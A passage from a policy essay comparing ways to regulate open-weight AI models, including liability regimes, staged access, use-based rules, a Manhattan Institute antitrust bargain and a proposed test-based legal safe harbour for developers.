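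A rule for functional files could cover models retrained mainly for a listed attack that perform the task far better than the original model. It would apply to the anonymous sympathiser and the protester who reposts a banned file, even if neither knows an attacker. Supporters would get a rule that does not require proof of the publisher's state of mind. Critics, and probably a court, would want an exemption for researchers who build such models to test defences. The rule would become less useful as ordinary models improved, because an attacker would no longer need a specialised one.

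Staged access would let a developer share weights with testers first, then with a larger group of researchers, and publish them only if nothing alarming turned up. Critics object that the developer or the government would decide which researchers were reputable enough to get access. *Position* (2025) proposes that any laboratory releasing a frontier model also publish a small "analog" model, made by distillation from the same data and objectives. Anyone could look for faults in the small model, and the developer could use what they learned to make the large one safer.

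The small model might lack the abilities that cause most concern, which would make it safer to publish but less useful for studying those abilities. A mandate to publish would also create a constitutional dispute, because if weights are speech, the First Amendment limits the government's power to require their publication as well as its power to forbid it. Closed laboratories could therefore resist a duty to share by using the same argument that protects open-weight developers.

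Holding developers liable for severe harm would avoid prior restraint. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) assessed a framework that combines liability with a compulsory test by CAISI, the federal testing centre. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the test would be only as effective as CAISI's staff and tools allowed. It considered liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, important to making the rest of the framework effective.

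Volokh's objections to damages apply here too, since liability would burden large companies most and volunteers who repost the weights least. It would also have little effect on a laboratory in Beijing. A cap on damages would make a large company less likely to stop publishing, but would leave victims of the worst attacks without full compensation.

Among people who oppose limits on weights, regulating use has the strongest support. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, argues that companies providing access to models can often prevent abuse most cheaply because they can see accounts, payments and patterns of questions. He cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This supports his claim that these companies are best placed to detect abuse, although the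 number of exchanges suggests that detection can come late.

Stout also wants open models to remain available for defence, because expensive subscriptions cannot protect billions of devices. Brookings' *Why Open-Weight Models Are Crucial for American AI Leadership* warns that policies impeding American open-weight developers could be the greatest threat to the country's position in AI. Regulating use would keep these benefits, but it would leave a private copy of a dangerous model uncontrolled until its user needed something from another company, such as genetic material or rented computing power. Supporters of restriction therefore accept use rules as an addition but doubt they are enough.

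The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, proposed a different bargain in October 2026. Frontier laboratories want protection from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against theft and distillation. Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer would grant it only to laboratories that agreed to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, according to the institute's *New Policy Memo*. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

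Gupta and his colleagues accept that such a model must be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and of little use to rivals who want to copy the laboratory's best work. They think a narrow range of models meets these conditions. They cite a 2025 CAISI test as evidence that open models can be secure. In that test, OpenAI's gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model tested.

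The proposal would replace some downloads of Chinese models with downloads of tested American ones, which should appeal to both camps. But it works only if laboratories value the antitrust protection enough to accept the schedule. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports scepticism from officials of both parties. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said existing law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. If he is right, the laboratories could get much of what they want without publishing anything.

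The bargain protects laboratories from antitrust claims but not from claims by victims of misuse. Congress could instead protect developers from misuse victims' claims if their releases passed tests by independent experts, including tests of retrained copies of the model. Developers could still legally publish without testing, but they would face more legal risk. This would burden speech less than a licence requirement and give companies a reason to look for dangers before release.

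Critics of restriction would worry that only large companies could afford the tests. Congress could reduce this problem by paying for the tests or exempting less capable models. Supporters would worry that a model could pass and still cause a disaster. The protection should therefore lapse if the developer hid results or published the model despite knowing of a serious danger.
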